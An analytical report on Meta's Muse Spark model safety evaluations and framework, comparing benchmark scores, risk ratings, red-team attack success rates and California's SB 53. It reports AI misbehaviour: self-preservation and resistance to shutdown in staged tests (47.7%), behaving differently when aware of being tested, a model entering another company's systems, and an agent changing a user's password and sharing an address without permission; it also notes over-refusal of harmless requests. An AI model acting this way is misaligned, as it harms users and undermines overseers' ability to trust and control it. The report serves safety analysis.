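The table compares some of Meta's results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and with the limits in the framework. All the scores come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which retested some older results.

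| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Meta's example limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving practical problems in virology experiments | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 | None |
| Refusing requests that could help make biological weapons (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | At least 80 |
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | None |
| Long attacks across several computers (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | None |
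| Staying honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 | At least 40 |
| Acting against its operators in staged situations (Agentic Misalignment, lower is better) | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | At most 50 |

Muse Spark was roughly level with its rivals in biology. In April it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the virology test but well below it on a test about human pathogens, 55.7 to 63.0. Meta wrote that it was "unable to rule out" that a public release without safeguards could materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. This is a cautious standard because it classifies a model as high-risk when the tests are inconclusive.

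Meta then added refusals on dangerous subjects, ways to detect and deter persistent abusers, and long-term monitoring of suspicious use. With these safeguards, it judged the residual risk "moderate or lower". The best published evidence for this is that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, against 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both below Meta's 80% minimum.

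Meta required a much lower refusal rate for requests disguised by an attacker. A system may answer unsafely up to 60% of the time under a standard set of attacks and still pass. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96.8%, so the limit did not affect its release, and a model that refused far less often would also have passed. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker changes tactics after each refusal. When Meta had other AI models attack Muse Spark in that way with general forbidden requests, they succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

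By July, the comparable rate for version 1.1 was 0.5%. The July report gives the first Muse Spark a rate of 25.2% instead of the earlier 44.6%, so Meta had probably changed the test, but the improvement in version 1.1 is too large to be explained by a change in the test.

### Hacking and the July rating

Meta tests models' hacking ability in two stages. The first uses short puzzles in which a model has to break into one practice target, and measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts works. This measure is deliberately generous, since a model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in five would succeed within ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category of puzzle as provisionally high-risk until it has taken harder tests.

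The first Muse Spark scored 79.0% overall, so it must have passed 75% in at least one category. It then did badly on the harder tests, and Meta rated it moderate. It completed none of the long attacks across several computers, and it scored 43.5% on CyberGym, far below the 66.6% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

Muse Spark 1.1 reached 97.0% on the puzzles, and it improved on the harder tests but still trailed rival models. In CyberGym, an AI agent gets a description of a known flaw in real software and must produce an input that triggers it. Version 1.1 succeeded on 59.0% of 1,507 tasks, against 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for a security version of GPT-5.5. The rivals' developers reported those figures using different settings, so the comparison is approximate.

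The gap was wider on ExploitGym, a newer benchmark where the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Version 1.1 solved 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, whereas OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

Even so, Meta wrote that it could not rule out a high rating in cybersecurity, and adopted that rating "conservatively". It could have made a reasonable case for moderate, as it had in April, by pointing out that the model almost never completed the long attacks. Meta chose the high rating partly because it was about to sell the model through an API, where developers can connect it to hacking tools. Version 1.1 trailed the best rivals by 9 points on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and trailed further in hacking. Meta's choice of the high rating is among the best evidence in its record that being behind did not make it less careful.

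The safeguards also made version 1.1 refuse some harmless requests, 5.7% of them on Meta's cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5. Attackers got harmful help from version 1.1 in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5, though Meta's model may have had an advantage on this measure because Meta wrote the benchmark. A company that cared only about winning over programmers would probably have accepted more risk for fewer refusals.

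### Misbehaviour in tests, and noticing the tests

Meta came closest to one of its own limits on Agentic Misalignment, a test that puts a model in staged situations where it might act to preserve itself or resist being discontinued. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%.

Meta published the limit at about the same time as it launched the model, so its staff had probably seen the result, or something close to it, when they chose 50%. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether they chose the number to fit the result, but it is hard to see why a company would otherwise tolerate misbehaviour in half of all cases when two rivals had none. Meta calls the 50% figure illustrative and applies it only to models with certain abilities, such as completing programming work that would take a professional at least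 two hours. The limit was too lenient to show that Muse Spark was safe. By July, Meta had cut the misbehaviour rate to 1.1%, which the framework had not required.

Scores on tests like this will be too favourable if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested Muse Spark before release and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. The model's output often included unprompted remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

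Meta looked for this effect in 20 evaluations and found it in three. None of the three tested for dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch, and they mostly used published test materials, which may have been in the model's training data. On Meta's private tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested. The finding therefore casts more doubt on the alignment scores than on the weapons and hacking scores.

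Muse Spark was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, scoring 42.9 on a test of this ability, close to GPT-5.4's 43.8 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.4. Apollo may have found a model that voices its suspicions more than others do, which is easier to deal with than one that has them silently. Meta acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. On a test of how well a model understands its own situation, Muse Spark scored 29.3 and version 1.1 scored 55.1, so the problem is likely to grow.

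### Who checked the results

Meta's own staff wrote the reports and assigned the ratings. Outsiders had narrower roles:

- Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for evaluation awareness.
- An external red team found a handful of ways around the refusals in Muse Spark, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.
- Irregular, a security company, built some of the hacking tests.
- Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio advised on the biological and chemical work, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

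None of these organisations appears to have had a say in the risk level or the release. Under the framework, that decision belongs to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, or to the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom he supervises. Naming them shows who is responsible, which "a leadership team" did not. But Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, and his success depends on launching them.

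Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, because benchmarks such as CyberGym are public and developers can buy access to the API, but they have to trust Meta on the most important ones. Meta sensibly measured dangerous abilities on a version without refusal training, which the public doesn't have, and kept some test questions and safeguards secret so that attackers could not prepare for them.

The reports are still much fuller than the Llama 4 model card. The Muse Spark report gives scores for dangerous abilities, comparisons with rivals and a risk level, and it includes embarrassing results such as the 47.7% and Apollo's finding. Meta promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published with the model, to say where its evaluations fell short, and in this case it did.

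### Reports on the later models

Meta has been less consistent about when it publishes these reports. The first Muse Spark report is dated 28 April, twenty days after launch, while the report on version 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day that version was released. The framework calls only for publication "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could cover both.

In June, Meta reported on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode that runs several copies of the model on a hard problem at once. Meta kept the same risk ratings. It did not rerun the hacking tests that involve tools, reasoning that users could reach this mode only through a chat window. It also left attackers who retrain the model out of its assessment, since nobody outside Meta had the weights. Both omissions were reasonable for a closed chat product, but they mean the test results can't justify an open release.

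Muse Wonder followed in October with a shorter model card. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out a high rating for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and judged the risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta promised a full report "soon" and referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", probably a renamed or revised version of the April framework, which itself had a new name. If Meta changed the thresholds as well as the title, the Wonder ratings may not be quite comparable with the Muse Spark ratings.

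Meta was close to the frontier by then. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives Muse Wonder Full 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But Meta had not published the full report by launch day, as in April, when the gap was similar. The July report was on time even though the gap was wider then, so trailing doesn't explain the delays.

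The most important missing report is the full evaluation of Muse Spark Open, which was not out when Meta published the weights. Under the framework, a move from closed deployment to open release is a reason to update a report promptly.

Such a report would need to show that the model stays at moderate risk after attackers have retrained it. In the invented example, refusals might keep novices' success rate at 12% with a closed model, but the rate could return to 32% once the weights are released. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could keep the rate down, but only if attackers can't easily retrain the model on that material.

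Before safeguards, version 1.1 was high-risk in biology and possibly in hacking, and version 1.2 was generally stronger. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. That may be true, since the framework requires Meta's staff to retrain a model on dangerous subjects before publishing its weights. But the evidence about the closed models doesn't show that the open model met the thresholds, and a report published after release can't prevent a mistaken release.

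### An incident and a delay

In August 2026, a Meta model entered another company's systems while being tested. The framework only partly covers such events. Its loss-of-control thresholds apply to models that outpace or deceive tests and models that escape monitoring. Meta lists models that get past an organisation's boundaries among "emerging" risks, for which it thinks the tests are not yet good enough to set a threshold. An accident during a test is also hard to predict from that test's results. The framework does call for an updated report if a model is involved in a "major incident", but it does not define "major".

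Falling behind is an unlikely explanation for Meta's accident, because OpenAI, which was well ahead of Meta, had suffered a more serious one in July, when its model attacked Hugging Face. Developers at every level were giving models more freedom to act, and their test environments did not always contain the models.

The months-long delay that Mark Zuckerberg cited in September is more informative about competition. He almost certainly meant the delay of the Muse agent, which had come out a week before he wrote, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) took him to mean a model. A Meta spokesperson used nearly the same words about the agent in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, which describes how the delay ended.

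Three unnamed people told the newspaper that Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, in August. Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, had released an agent that was becoming popular. Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of the people said Wang and Friedman knew about safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released the agent on 8 September. The spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct prompted the release, and said Meta had delayed the product "to make sure we got this right".

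Both accounts can be partly true. Meta seems to have waited for months, which is more than a careless company would do, and then stopped waiting when a competitor appeared. The sources' account depends on what three people remembered or chose to share about one meeting, and they may have disagreed with the decision. On their account, the pressure came from Meta's fear of losing a new market to a tiny company, not from trailing the best models, although years of watching OpenAI and Anthropic launch first probably strengthened that fear.

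The damage so far seems small. The Indian Express mentions a few safety problems among more than 6.6 million downloads, such as the agent giving a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission. These problems are far from catastrophic, so the framework doesn't apply to them, and a company can follow a policy on biological weapons exactly while still being hasty with a consumer product.

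### How much the law explains

On 18 July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta still had to obey the Act, so by refusing it mainly lost a simpler way to prove compliance. Meta refused a few months after Llama 4, when it was far behind, but it had also kept its multimodal models out of Europe in September 2024, when it was much closer to the frontier.

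Panels of outside experts grade companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Meta received an F in December 2024, the lowest grade of the six companies assessed, and a D in both July and December 2025. Over the same three editions, Anthropic rose from C to C+ and OpenAI from D+ to C+. Meta's first framework probably accounts for some of its rise from F to D. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its standards may be demanding, but it applied the same ones to Meta's rivals. All three editions came out before version 2 of the framework and the Muse reports, so they don't show whether Meta has improved since.

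California then made some of these practices compulsory through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which its governor signed in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months before Meta's new framework. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The table matches these duties with what Meta added.

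| New in Meta's version 2 | What SB 53 requires | Does the law explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage from 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The same figure, also including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Coverage of models stronger than Meta's own earlier ones | Nothing similar | No |
| Baseline without general-purpose AI | Developers may disregard information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model | Probably |
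| "Substantially contribute" | Risks to which a model would "materially contribute" | Probably |
| Loss of control | Models that evade the control of their developer or user count as a catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Preparedness reports | A public report with a summary of the risk assessment, before or at release | Largely, though Meta gives more detail |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for the authorities | Regular summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
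| Confidential reporting by staff, with updates on what happened | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates | Yes |
| Yearly review, and published reasons for changes | The same | Yes |
| Numerical limits and named decision-makers | Developers must describe thresholds and governance, without numbers or names | Partly |

The wording is also similar. Meta's protocol for staff covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is almost the phrase in the Californian law. Meta probably would not have worded this clause the same way without the law.

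SB 53 probably also explains Meta's change of baseline, the most important change for a trailing developer. Under the law, a company can't dismiss a danger because another company's chatbot already gives the same information, since only sources other than foundation models count. Meta would have had difficulty defending its old baseline to a Californian regulator. The law applies equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so this tightening did not depend on Meta's position in the race.

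The law may also be behind the looser clauses. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Center for AI Policy had complained in 2025 that no US law required Meta to keep its promises, and SB 53 now did. A company facing such penalties has reason to prefer more flexible wording than "do not release" and "stop development", and to call its numerical limits illustrative and subject to revision, as Meta does. This is an inference, since Meta has not given this explanation for the change. A binding promise is worth more than a voluntary one even if its wording is softer, although $1 million is a trivial sum for Meta.

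The law has gaps too. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models deceiving their developers outside tests. A model that gained access to another company's systems during a test without hurting anyone might not count. The law also requires a public summary before or at release. Meta published a short post about Muse Spark on 8 April, but whether that was enough depends partly on whether the model reached 10^26 operations, and Meta has not disclosed even the model's size.

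Meta went further than the law required in some ways. SB 53 did not require it to rate a model with middling hacking ability as possibly high-risk, publish the 47.7% figure, or extend its framework to models that improve only on Meta's own earlier ones. This may be partly due to the people Meta hired in 2025, many of whom had worked at companies that already published such reports. Some of it is also easier with closed models, because a high rating then leads to more refusals and monitoring rather than a cancelled release.
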